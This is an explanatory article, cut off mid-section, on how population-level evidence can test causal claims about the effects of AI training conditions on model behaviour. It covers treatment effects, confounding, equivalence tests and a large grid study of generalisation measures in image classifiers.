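# Testing causal links between AI training conditions and model behaviour using population-level evidence

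## What it means to say that training caused a behaviour

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, acquires its behaviour in training. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, first so that the model predicts a very large body of text and later so that its answers earn high scores from reward signals. When a model does something odd or harmful, developers and researchers look for a cause in its training, and may suspect a data source, a reward signal or a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A training condition is any feature of a model's training that someone proposes as a cause. Training the model again to check the proposal usually costs too much, so most tests rely on population-level evidence, which consists of patterns across many training runs, published models, documents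 or conversations rather than the close study of one case.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit some OpenAI models had of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors to a reward signal meant to give ChatGPT a playful, nerdy style. This causal claim is false if a model trained without that reward, but identical in every other respect, would have mentioned goblins just as often. OpenAI never trained that model. The claim therefore requires more than showing that the reward came before the habit and that the models with the reward were the ones with the habit.

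### The treatment effect

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances, and it can be strict or probabilistic. Igelström, Craig and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022), a glossary for epidemiologists. In their example, saying that an umbrella kept someone dry can mean that the person would certainly have got wet without it, or only that they would have been more likely to get wet. The probabilistic form suits language models because they can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

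König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, gave the idea an exact form for large models:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The letter ψ (psi) stands for the recipe, the full set of choices that define a training run: architecture, data, compute, optimiser settings and the random seed (a number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights). The treatment a is a change to that recipe, such as adding a reward signal. The outcome y is whatever the researcher measures, such as the number of answers per thousand that mention a goblin. It is written y(a) when the developer makes the change and y(∅) when the developer changes nothing. E means the expected value, an average over the chance variation that remains between runs of the same recipe. The treatment effect τ (tau) is the expected outcome under the changed recipe minus the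 expected outcome under the unchanged one. Suppose the recipe gives 4 goblin answers per thousand with the reward and 1 without it. The effect is then 3 per thousand.

An effect on a rare behaviour can look large as a ratio but small as a difference. In an example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), 3 people in a million develop a disease with a treatment and 1 in a million without it. The treatment triples the risk but adds two cases per million.

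The definition includes the recipe ψ because a condition can have a strong effect in one recipe and none in another, and an average over many recipes can hide this difference. *Causal Inference* illustrates this with a fictional family of 20 Greek gods and a heart transplant. Ten of the gods would die if everyone had the operation and ten would die if nobody did, so the average effect is zero, even though the operation would kill six of them and save six others. Similarly, a reward signal that increased flattery in half of all recipes and reduced it in the other half could have an average effect of zero.

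A treatment effect must also be defined relative to a specific alternative. According to the textbook, "the effect of aspirin" is meaningless until someone states the dose, the duration and what the patient would do instead. Similarly, a developer who removes a data source must either replace it with other text or train on less, and the measured effect of the source can depend on which they choose.

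Researchers must also choose what to hold fixed. Those who average over random seeds treat whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026). Their example is data attribution, the search for the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Text that a model meets late in training has more influence on it, so an example's influence depends on the order of the data. One method estimates what an example would contribute if the developer reshuffled the data and trained again, and another estimates what it contributed to this particular model, given the actual order of its data. The two estimates can differ and both be correct. A developer planning the next model probably wants the first, and someone investigating an incident wants the second.

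### Random assignment, confounders and exchangeability

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a transplant, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Training runs are easier to compare in principle, since a developer can follow a recipe twice and change one thing. König and colleagues define the ideal experiment as training many models with the treatment and many without it, then comparing the averages.

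If the runs also differ in other respects, such as their seeds or the order of their data, random assignment keeps those differences from systematically favouring either group. A coin toss decides which runs get the condition, and nothing about a run can influence the toss. With enough runs, the two groups become similar in everything except the condition, including features that nobody recorded. The difference between their averages then estimates the treatment effect.

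What goes wrong without the coin is a matter of simple subtraction, which Greenland and Robins set out in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (2009), a review of their own work from the 1980s. Let group A be the models with the condition and group B the models without it. The researcher wants to know how A would have behaved without the condition, cannot observe that, and uses B's behaviour in its place. The observed difference between the groups is then

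(A with the condition − A without it) + (A without the condition − B without it).

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the condition on A. The right-hand bracket is a difference that would have existed anyway, which Greenland and Robins call confounding. This difference is zero under the assumption of exchangeability, which is that models with and without the condition would have behaved alike, on average, had their conditions been the same.

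Greenland and Robins caution that a fair random assignment procedure can still produce unequal groups. Serious imbalance becomes less likely as the groups get larger, and a properly calculated confidence interval accounts for the remaining risk. With only three training runs in each group, that interval may be so wide that even a carefully run experiment is nearly uninformative.

A confounder is something that influences both the training condition and the behaviour. Epidemiologists draw these relations as diagrams in which an arrow runs from cause to effect. For example, compute could confound a study of whether training on a million licensed books makes models invent fewer citations. One arrow runs from compute to the condition, because developers with large compute budgets can also afford the licence. Another runs from compute to the behaviour, because larger models may invent fewer citations.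 The study tests whether a third arrow runs from the condition to the behaviour. Even if the books had no effect, models trained on them would still invent fewer citations than other models. Igelström and colleagues call the route through compute a back-door path. A confounder can also work against a real effect and hide it.

Comparing only models with equal compute would block that path. The comparison is then fair if models of equal compute are exchangeable, which requires that there is no other common cause. Data on existing models cannot establish this, so the case for it has to rest on experiments or on knowledge of how developers choose their training recipes. Holding everything else constant is not safe either. If the books reduce invented citations by making the model better informed, comparing only equally well-informed models removes part of the effect under study. Greenland and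 Robins describe the same error in research on heart disease, where studies of diet often adjusted for cholesterol measured after the diet had begun.

### Why frontier runs need substitutes

The ideal experiment is too expensive to run on the largest models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours of computing on H100 chips. At that rate, ten runs with a condition and ten without it would cost $9.8 billion, and they would test only one condition in one training recipe. Developers do experiment a good deal on a smaller scale. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to scaling experiments, synthetic data and other research.

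König and colleagues sort the affordable substitutes into a few strategies. Researchers can run a controlled experiment on a cheaper proxy, usually a smaller model. The proxy can also be a cheaper treatment, such as fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on a finished model) instead of training from scratch, or a cheaper measurement. Researchers can also compare released models, which developers trained and published for their own reasons, and look for relations between training recipe and behaviour. Or they can work within a single training run and compare, for example, documents included in the training data with similar documents that were left out. In a variant of the single-run method, the researcher plants random signals in the training data and, instead of using left-out documents, calculates the score those signals would be expected to get if the model had not been trained on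 them.

### Four kinds of validity

Each substitute requires assumptions that the ideal experiment would not. König and colleagues sort these assumptions using four kinds of validity from the social sciences. Suppose the question is whether training on users' approval ratings makes a chatbot flatter people.

Statistical validity concerns whether an estimate from a limited sample is reliable. If two runs with the ratings flatter more than two runs without them, the difference may be no larger than the differences between identical runs. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused a reliable difference. The models trained on ratings may also be newer, with many other changes in their data. External validity concerns whether a causal effect carries over to the recipe of interest. The ratings may make a small model flatter people more but have no effect on a model a hundred times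 larger. Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and the measurement match the question. A count of the phrase "great question" will miss a chatbot that flatters people by agreeing with their mistakes.

The table gives König and colleagues' verdicts. Interference means that treating one unit changes another unit's outcome. A model family is a set of models that share most of their recipe.

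| Substitute | Main threat | Further concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | External | None built in, provided the researchers train enough of them |
| Cheaper treatment or measurement | Construct | None built in |
| Comparison of released models | Internal (confounding and selection) | Statistical, where documented models are few; external, where the effect differs between families |
| One run, groups of documents | Internal (interference and unlike groups) | External, since an average does not give the effect of any one document |
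| One run, calculated comparison | Internal (interference) | Statistical, external and construct, depending on the method |

Evidence is mixed on whether results from small models carry over to larger ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (weights) from models that used a thousandth of the compute. Other work that König and colleagues cite found that experiments on small models could lead researchers to choose the wrong training data once other settings changed. And a behaviour that appears only above a certain size cannot be observed in smaller models. Researchers cannot tell from small models alone which of these situations they are in.

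Researchers sometimes test a treatment that takes less compute than the one they want to learn about. In privacy research, for example, many studies measure how readily a model reveals private text from its training data by fine-tuning the model on that text several times. In ordinary pretraining, a model typically sees a document once, early on, and forgets much of it. The fine-tuning experiments measure a real causal effect, but of a different treatment, and they tend to overstate how much private text a model would reveal after ordinary pretraining.

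A survey of released models can include the very largest, so it avoids the problem of scale. But adjusting for a confounder requires knowing its value, and developers often don't disclose the composition of their training data, even when they publish the weights. König and colleagues observe that such studies have made surprisingly little use of the statistical methods that other fields developed for the purpose.

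These verdicts are argued from examples, and nobody has measured how often each strategy leads to a wrong answer. A good survey of released models may well give better evidence than a careless experiment on small ones. An entry of "none built in" means only that the strategy adds no threat of its own. A study that combines strategies, for instance by fine-tuning each model in a survey, faces the threats of both.

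### Three kinds of population

The size of a sample depends on what counts as one unit, and population-level studies of AI training use three quite different units.

In the most direct case, the unit is a training run or the resulting model. The models may come from a sweep, in which researchers train a set of models while systematically varying chosen settings, or they may be released models from many developers. Any training condition can vary between them, so researchers can in principle test any causal claim. The samples are small because each unit requires a full training run.

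Researchers can also compare documents within one training run, which are far more plentiful than runs. The treatment is including a document in the training data, and the outcome is some aspect of the model's response to it, such as how well the model predicts the text. All the documents share one architecture and one set of reward signals, so comparing them cannot show the effects of either. This design is suited to narrower questions, mostly about what a model memorises.

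Conversations after deployment are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to misread. They differ in their users, their subjects and the instructions the model received, but all conversations with a given model share the same training. From a million of them, researchers can estimate the rate of a behaviour very precisely, but they still have only one observation of the training condition. Comparing one version of a chatbot with the next adds one more observation, and the developer will usually have changed many things between the two. When OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had selected the nerdy personality, it was comparing instructions to the model, so it had to examine the training itself before it could attribute the behaviour to the reward.

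## When a pattern across models can refute a causal claim

A causal claim by itself seldom predicts a pattern across models. Suppose someone claims that training on users' approval ratings makes chatbots flatter people. Chatbots trained on ratings should then flatter more than chatbots trained without them, but only if the two groups are otherwise comparable, the test detects flattery and the sample is large enough. If the difference does not appear, either the claim is false or one of those assumptions is. Whether a pattern can refute a causal claim therefore depends on how much is being claimed and how well supported the assumptions are.

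### What different claims predict

"Approval ratings cause flattery" could mean that training on approval ratings always produces flattery. A single model that was trained on them and does not flatter would refute this claim, without a comparison group. Because a language model's answers vary, the claim needs a threshold, such as flattery in at least 1% of answers. If a model shows no flattery in 3,000 randomly chosen test conversations, its true rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The refutation holds only if the model really was trained on approval ratings, the test conversations are of the kind the claim covers, and the scoring detects flattery.

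Few people make claims this strong, just as few say that every smoker gets lung cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes how philosophers moved from David Hume's definition, in which effects invariably follow their causes, to theories in which a cause changes the probability of its effect. Similarly, a developer might claim that ratings raise the average rate of flattery by at least five points. A difference reliably below five points contradicts this claim if the groups are exchangeable. The developer also has to specify the population, since the average for small models can differ from the average for large ones.

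A claim about mechanism predicts something more specific. If licensed books reduce invented citations only by making models better informed, then equally well-informed models should invent citations at the same rate whether or not they were trained on the books. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relation screening off: once the intermediate step is known, the original cause provides no further information about the effect. Testing for it requires holding the intermediate step fixed, which would be a mistake when measuring the whole effect of the books. Statisticians call this a test of conditional independence, and researchers have run such tests on sets of trained networks.

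The test can fail even when the mechanism is right. If the researcher records knowledge only as "high" or "low", models with the books may know more than other models in the same band, and a difference in citations will remain. Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. A model without the books may be well informed because it is large, and size may also reduce invented citations in other ways. Comparing equally well-informed models would then mean comparing smaller models that had the books with larger ones that did not.

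Finally, someone may claim that ratings contributed to a particular chatbot's flattery. A pattern across other models can contradict this only if the chatbot responds to ratings as those models do.

| Claim | Pattern that would contradict it | Added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The condition always produces the behaviour | One model with the condition and without the behaviour | The model had the condition; the test detects the behaviour |
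| It raises the average rate by at least *d* | A difference reliably below *d* | Exchangeable groups, if necessary after adjustment; a stated population |
| It works only through mechanism M | A difference between models that are equal in M | An accurate measure of M; no hidden common causes |
| It contributed in this one model | No effect in any comparable model | This model responds as the others do |

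A much weaker claim is that ratings affect flattery in at least one recipe. No survey can contradict it, because that recipe may be one nobody has tried. In the philosopher Ellery Eells's terms, a positive cause raises the probability of its effect in every background context, a negative cause lowers it in every context, and a neutral factor changes it in none. Any other factor is a mixed cause. Someone who first says that ratings increase flattery, and after a failed test says only that they matter somehow, has retreated from claiming that ratings are a positive cause to claiming that they are a cause of some kind, whether positive, negative or mixed.

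### How a real effect can leave no correlation

A condition can influence a behaviour along two paths that cancel out. Weinberger's *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* describes a standard example from a 1976 paper by Hesslow. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots through their effect on the blood. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pills prevent pregnancy. If the two effects were equally strong, women who took the pill would have clots as often as women who did not, even though the pill affected their risk in both ways.

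Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who developed methods for inferring causes from statistical data, rule out such cases by assumption. A causal diagram implies that certain variables will be independent of each other, sometimes only after others are held fixed. They assume, in what they call the faithfulness condition, that the data contain no other independencies. If this condition holds and there is enough data to establish that two variables are independent, a researcher may infer that neither causes the other.

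The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes faithfulness as a principle of method, by which researchers should prefer a diagram that implies the observed independence to one that only allows it. Nancy Cartwright and Holly Andersen reply that violations are widespread. Some systems are structured so that effects cancel, as when a gene codes for a protein while suppressing a second gene that codes for the same protein.

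AI development could easily produce this kind of cancellation. Suppose that adding text from internet forums raises a model's rate of insulting answers from 2% to 8%. The developer notices and adds politeness training until the rate is back at 2%. If every developer did this, released models with forum text would insult people no more often than models without it. The forum text would have no overall effect under current practice, but it would still raise the rate by six percentage points for any developer who left out the politeness training. Near-cancellation is also a problem, because a small sample cannot distinguish a weak correlation from none.

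A confounder can also mask an effect. In the following invented survey, large models show a behaviour less often than small ones, and developers have mostly applied the condition to large models.

| | Small models | Large models | All 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the condition | 15 models, rate 30% | 5 models, rate 10% | 25% |
| With the condition | 5 models, rate 40% | 15 models, rate 20% | 25% |

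The condition adds 10 points in each size class, yet both pooled averages are 25%. The average is (15 × 30 + 5 × 10) / 20 for untreated models (those without the condition) and (5 × 40 + 15 × 20) / 20 for treated models. Without the condition, the treated models would have averaged (5 × 30 + 15 × 10) / 20, or 15%, which is 10 points below the untreated average, so the condition's 10-point effect only closes that gap.

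A more lopsided survey would reverse the sign of the apparent effect. If 18 of the 20 untreated models were small and 18 of the 20 treated models were large, the pooled rates would be 28% without the condition and 22% with it. The condition would appear to reduce a behaviour that it increases in every model. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing models within each size class recovers the true effect in this example, but only because the researcher knows every model's size and size is the only confounder.

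Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, produced this kind of masking in networks they trained themselves. They asked how the number of examples of a pattern in the training data affects how well a model learns it. The data came from artificial languages, each generated by a probabilistic automaton, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another and emitting a symbol at each move. In the correlational version of the experiment, they drew training data from many automata, counted how often a chosen symbol happened to occur and compared the count with the trained model's error on that symbol. In the causal version, they changed the sampling to control exactly how often the symbol occurred.

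Across automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, when the researchers set the number of examples of a symbol, more examples reduced the error. In the correlational data, the error rose with the number of examples until about 250 occurrences and only then fell. It rose at first because automata that rarely produced the symbol tended to be easier to learn. The researchers also varied only the probabilities of a single 40-state automaton, keeping its structure fixed. At some states, the causal curve fell steeply while the correlational curve stayed roughly flat or rose.

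These experiments show that masking can happen in trained language models, but not how often it happens in surveys of real ones. The researchers used artificial languages, which made exact counting possible, and trained each type of network at only one size. Confounding is probably harder to remove in ordinary text, where tasks overlap and can't be counted exactly.

Sometimes a survey shows no correlation because the training condition hardly varies. If every developer trains on Wikipedia, a survey of their models can't show how Wikipedia affects behaviour. König and colleagues list as a separate assumption that every version of the treatment the claim concerns must occur in the data, which statisticians call positivity. Unlike exchangeability, positivity is easy to check. A researcher who adjusts for a confounder also needs the treatment to vary at each level of that confounder. If all the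 untreated models in the invented survey were small and all the treated ones large, the pooled rates would be 30% and 20%, and the researcher could not compare treated with untreated models of the same size class.

A survey can also miss an effect that appears only above a threshold. A data source might have no effect until it makes up 5% of the training text, and a survey in which no model exceeds 2% would then find nothing. Or the condition may matter only in models larger than any in the survey. In both cases the null result is correct for the surveyed models but does not apply to models above the threshold.

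Effects with opposite signs in different models can also average out to zero, as the effects of heart transplants did among the Greek gods. König and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for surveys. Pooling several model families gives a larger sample and a more precise estimate, but it averages over effects that may differ between families. Estimating each family's effect separately avoids this but needs more data from each family, which researchers usually lack.

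### What a null result can rule out

Even with perfectly comparable groups, a small study leaves a wide range of possible effects. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns a condition to ten of twenty models, and the rate of the behaviour varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

10 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 4.5 points.

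For samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 standard errors, or 9.4 points, on either side of the observed difference. An observed difference of zero is therefore compatible with anything from a 9-point reduction to a 9-point increase, and an observed difference of 3 points is compatible with both no effect and a 12-point increase. A study of this design would fail to find a statistically significant difference about 44% of the time if the true effect were 10 points, and about 80% of the time if it were 5 points.

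Asking each model more questions does little to narrow the interval. Suppose the researcher measured each model's rate, around 25%, with 100 questions. Chance variation in the answers then has a standard deviation of about 4 points, while the total standard deviation is 10. Because independent sources of variation combine as squares, an unlimited number of questions would reduce the total only to about 9 and the interval to about plus or minus 8.5 points. The remaining variation is between models, and reducing its effect requires more models. An interval of plus or minus 2 points would require about 190 models in each group.

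A null result becomes informative when the researcher decides in advance how large an effect must be to matter, a limit called the smallest effect of interest. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out every effect at least that large, in either direction, whereas an ordinary significance test checks only whether they rule out an effect of zero. In the usual equivalence test, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval and concludes that the effect is smaller than the limit if the whole interval lies between the negative and positive limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

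With ten models per group, the 90% interval is plus or minus 7.8 points. Suppose the researcher has set the limit at 10 points and observes a difference of 1 point. The interval runs from about −6.8 to 8.8, so the study supports the claim that the condition changes the average rate by less than 10 points in this population of recipes. This contradicts the claim that the condition adds at least 10 points. If the limit had been 5 points, no result could have supported the corresponding claim, because the interval is wider than the permitted range of −5 to 5. The study would need about 70 models per group to have an 80% chance of meeting the 5-point limit when the true effect is zero.

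The limit has to come from the claim or the decision that depends on it. For a rare but serious behaviour, it may have to be very low. In a service that gives 100 million answers a day, even an increase of one per thousand would mean 100,000 more answers showing the behaviour each day. The researcher needs to set the limit before seeing the data, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a limit that the study passes.

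Equivalence tests account for chance variation but not for confounding. If the invented survey had 1,000 models per group instead of 20, with the same mix of sizes and a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed difference would still be near zero, and the 95% interval would shrink to about plus or minus 0.9 points. The survey would then pass an equivalence test with a limit of 2 points, even though the true effect was 10. A larger sample makes this error more convincing. Sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change a conclusion, is a better guard against this error.

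### Average effects and single models

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an average effect is a causal fact. Cartwright proposed in 1979 that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context, a requirement known as contextual unanimity. Brian Skyrms's weaker version requires only that a cause raise the probability in at least one context and lower it in none. John Dupré objected by imagining a rare gene that makes smoking protect against lung cancer. If a few people had this gene, smoking would no longer count as a cause of lung cancer in the population under either rule, and hardly anyone would accept that.

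Eells defended unanimity by tying causal claims to populations. In his view, smoking is a positive cause among people without the gene, a negative cause among those with it and a mixed cause in the population as a whole. Dupré preferred to average over a fair sample, one that represents the whole population. On his definition, C causes E if

Σ P(E | C and B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not C and B) × P(B).

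Here B is a background context, and each sum runs over all such contexts. In the survey of small and large models, half of the 40 models are small, so the left side is ½ × 40% + ½ × 20% = 30% and the right side is ½ × 30% + ½ × 10% = 20%. The condition is therefore a cause on Dupré's definition, even though the pooled rates are equal. It is also a cause on Eells's definition, as long as size is the only background factor that matters.

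The two definitions give different answers when effects have opposite signs. Suppose a condition adds 20 points in small models and subtracts 10 in large ones. The average effect is +5 points in a population with equal numbers of each, but −2.5 points if three quarters of the models are large. Eells raised the same problem with an example in which smoking harms people who do not exercise and protects those who do, and he called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". On this view, a law of nature should not change because more people start exercising.

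Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, accepted that the answer depends on how many people exercise and saw nothing wrong with that. Discovering a subgroup with the opposite effect adds to the claim about the whole population without refuting it. He also pointed out that controlled experiments, the best evidence available, measure only an average effect, so someone who insists on unanimity would have to conclude that they reveal almost nothing about what causes what in the population.

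He also objected that there would be too many contexts to check. With *n* yes-or-no background factors there are 2ⁿ contexts, so 31 factors would give about as many contexts as there are people. The problem is worse for language models, since ten yes-or-no choices in a training recipe give 1,024 contexts and a survey may include only a few dozen models. Nobody could confirm that a condition raises a behaviour in every context, but one well-tested exception would refute the claim.

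Christopher Hitchcock regards the dispute as largely verbal, because Eells and Dupré agree about which factors make a difference but disagree about which of them to call causes. Their positions are also mathematically close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*, Eells himself proposed the difference between the two sides of Dupré's formula as a measure of average causal significance. Weinberger argues that the dispute arose because philosophers at the time lacked a full theory of confounding. To remove confounding, a researcher needs to hold fixed only enough factors to block the non-causal paths. The resulting average is still a causal quantity, even if the effect varies within the group.

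That seems right for claims about averages, but it does not settle what caused a particular model's behaviour. In the encyclopedia's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it and Billy's misses. Billy's throw made the bottle more likely to break but did not break it. Similarly, a reward signal could increase flattery in most training recipes and still have contributed nothing to a particular chatbot whose flattery came from its instructions.

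Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, a blog at the University of California, Los Angeles, defines the individual causal effect as Y(1, u) − Y(0, u), the difference between unit *u*'s outcome with the treatment and its outcome without it. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for each unit, but averages from a randomised experiment can still put bounds on how often a condition made the difference, at least for a behaviour that each model either has or lacks.

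Suppose the behaviour appears in 40% of the models with a randomly assigned condition and in 10% of those without it. Then at least 30% of models would have the behaviour with the condition but not without it. A randomly chosen model that has both the condition and the behaviour therefore has at least a 75% chance (30 out of 40) of being one that would have lacked the behaviour without the condition. If the rates are 25% in both groups, that chance could be anywhere from zero to 100%, because the condition might do nothing, or it might cause the behaviour in a quarter of all models and prevent it in another quarter. A zero average effect therefore does not rule out that the condition caused the behaviour in a particular model. Knowing more about the model can narrow the range, and the blog shows that one way to learn more is to combine experimental with observational data.

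### Whether observation alone can refute

In the early twentieth century the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Scientists derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments, conditions and background theory. When the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

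A defender of the claim about approval ratings could use this argument after any null result. The test may have missed subtler flattery, or the models trained on ratings may also have had more training against flattery. These replies are reasonable if someone then tests them. Human readers can check a sample of the conversations for subtle flattery, and the researchers can compare models with similar anti-flattery training. If the difference still does not appear, neither reply explains the null result. If the defender keeps answering null results with new, untested explanations, the claim no longer predicts anything.

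On a strict view, comparisons of existing models can never refute a causal claim, because they always rely on the auxiliary assumption of exchangeability, which observation cannot establish. A critic can always propose a hidden confounder strong enough to have masked the effect. On this view, only an experiment that assigns the training condition can count against the claim.

A single model that was trained on the ratings and does not flatter refutes the claim that training on the ratings always produces flattery. A confounder cannot explain this model away, because the claim allows no exceptions. Duhem's argument still applies, since the apparent counterexample could come from an error in the measurement or in the developer's training record, but researchers can check both without any causal assumption.

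The strict view also fails for claims of very large effects. In the survey of 40 models, those with the condition showed the behaviour 25% of the time. Their rate without the condition could not have been below zero, so the condition added at most 25 percentage points to their average, and a claimed increase of 30 points in those models would be wrong. This limit holds however different the two groups were, because calculating it requires no data from the untreated models. For a behaviour that appears in only 1% of answers from treated models, the same reasoning limits the increase to one point.

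Most disputed claims are more modest. If a chatbot mentions goblins in 4 answers per thousand and someone attributes 3 of those to a reward signal, the claim is below the maximum of 4, so that limit cannot refute it. To refute it, a researcher would need good grounds for treating other models as comparable, or would have to train the model again without the reward.

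## Evidence from models trained for the purpose

Researchers who train their own models can decide which ones get a training condition. The simplest kind of sweep takes a few values for each setting and trains a model for every combination. Each learning rate then occurs equally often with each model size, so neither can confound the effect of the other. Because of the cost, most such sweeps use small models. Several of the best documented used image classifiers to study generalisation, which is how well a network performs on examples it did not see in training. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the error rate on new examples minus that on the training examples.

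### A grid of 2,187 networks

Sharpness is one proposed explanation of generalisation. Training ends at a minimum, a set of weights with low training error. The minimum is sharp if a small change to the weights raises that error a lot, and flat if only a large change does. On this account, settings such as a high learning rate lead training to flatter minima, which make the gap between training and test error smaller. Alternatively, the learning rate might affect both sharpness and the gap, without sharpness affecting the gap.

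Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested sharpness along with about 40 other measures. They varied seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimisation algorithm, dropout and weight decay (the last two are methods of preventing overfitting). Each setting had three values, and they trained a network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They stopped training each network when it reached a fixed low loss on the training data. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and that alone would have predicted the gap between training and test performance. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

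For each measure, they checked whether, in every pair of networks, the one with the higher value also had the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. The most successful version of sharpness, which scales the change in each weight to that weight's size, scored 0.48, so it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly.

A measure can do fairly well on this test without explaining much. Jiang and colleagues imagined one that reflects a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random. It would score 0.36 in their grid because depth strongly affects the gap. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth measure's score fell to 0.11, while sharpness scored 0.52. Sharpness scored highest when only depth (0.82) or learning rate (0.76)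 varied, and lowest when only dropout varied (0.15).

### Conditional mutual information, step by step

Comparing networks that differ only in learning rate doesn't show whether sharpness causes the gap, because the learning rate could affect each separately. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a five-step calculation to test whether sharpness still carries information about the gap once the settings are known.

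1. For each pair of networks, record whether the first has the higher sharpness (V_μ = +1 or −1) and whether it has the larger gap (V_g = +1 or −1).
2. Choose up to two settings and group the pairs by the values of those settings in both networks. One group might contain every pair in which the first network had a learning rate of 0.1 and the second 0.01.
3. In each group, calculate the mutual information between the two signs, Σ p(V_μ, V_g) log [p(V_μ, V_g) / (p(V_μ) p(V_g))], where the sum runs over the four combinations of signs. It is zero if knowing one sign does not help to predict the other.
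4. Average over the groups, then divide by the uncertainty about V_g that remains once the chosen settings are known. The result lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for every choice of up to two settings and keep the lowest result.

In this invented example, sharpness only moves with the learning rate. The percentages show how often the first network of a pair has the higher sharpness, the larger gap, both or neither.

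| Pairs | Both | Sharpness only | Gap only | Neither | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network has the lower learning rate | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| First network has the higher learning rate | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 0 |
| All pairs | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% | 0.32 |

In the top row, the first network is sharper in 90% of pairs and has the larger gap in 90%. Both happen together in 81%, which is 0.9 × 0.9, as expected if the two are independent. The same holds in the second row. But across all pairs, sharpness and the gap agree 82% of the time, and the mutual information (using logarithms to base 2) is

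0.82 × log₂(0.41 / 0.25) + 0.18 × log₂(0.09 / 0.25) ≈ 0.32.

Grouping by learning rate reduces this to zero, so step 5 would give this measure a score of zero.

In the real grid, sharpness scored 0.174 with no grouping. Its lowest score was 0.115 when grouping by one setting and 0.054 when grouping by two. The number of weights in a network, another measure, fell from 0.020 to zero, and a random measure scored 0.0004. So sharpness carried some information about the gap that no two settings could account for.

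The score does not show the direction of a relationship. A measure derived from a theoretical bound on the gap scored 0.056, slightly higher than sharpness, even though networks with higher values of the measure had smaller gaps, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Using the score to support a theory therefore requires a separate check of the sign.

### What the grid leaves uncontrolled

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that grouping by two settings leaves some confounding in place if three or more settings influence both a measure and the gap. Grouping by all seven would not help, because with one network per combination, each group would contain a single pair and the score would be zero for any measure. Reading a score of zero as the absence of a causal link also relies on faithfulness, the assumption that effects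 do not happen to cancel.

A more basic problem is that the researchers chose the learning rate but not the sharpness. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not set a measure directly, since it results from the data, the model and the training procedure together. Their grid is therefore an experiment on whether the learning rate affects sharpness and the gap, but it provides only observational evidence on whether sharpness affects the gap. Some other property that training produces along with sharpness may be the real cause.

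Researchers can try to control a measure directly by penalising it during training. If this fails to improve generalisation, Jiang and colleagues argue, the result is hard to interpret. The penalty may make training harder in other ways, or ordinary training may already be reducing the measure, so the penalty adds nothing.

Researchers can also alter the weights after training. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss this for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two categories with a flat boundary. The size of its weights can predict its error on new data, but multiplying every weight by ten does not move the boundary, so the error rate stays the same. The weights' size reflects how the data and the training procedure interacted, and does not cause the errors. Similarly, Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rewriting a neural network's weights can make its minimum much sharper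 without changing its output. This counts against the claim that sharpness, so defined, itself harms generalisation, but the sharpness that training produces could still be a sign of something that does. Sharpness measures that scale the weight changes they test to the size of each weight are much less sensitive to simple rescaling.

### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite and colleagues also objected to averaging over a grid. Suppose a measure predicts the direction of change correctly in 95 of 100 comparisons between settings and is wrong every time in the other five. Its average error of 5% looks excellent, but a theory based on it fails completely in those five cases, which may show what is wrong with the theory.

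They trained networks on their own grid of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and amount of training data, using ten random seeds for each combination. Each comparison was between two combinations that differed in one setting, which gave 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error was the share of those pairs in which a measure got the direction of the change in the gap wrong, and they judged each measure by its highest sign-error in any comparison.

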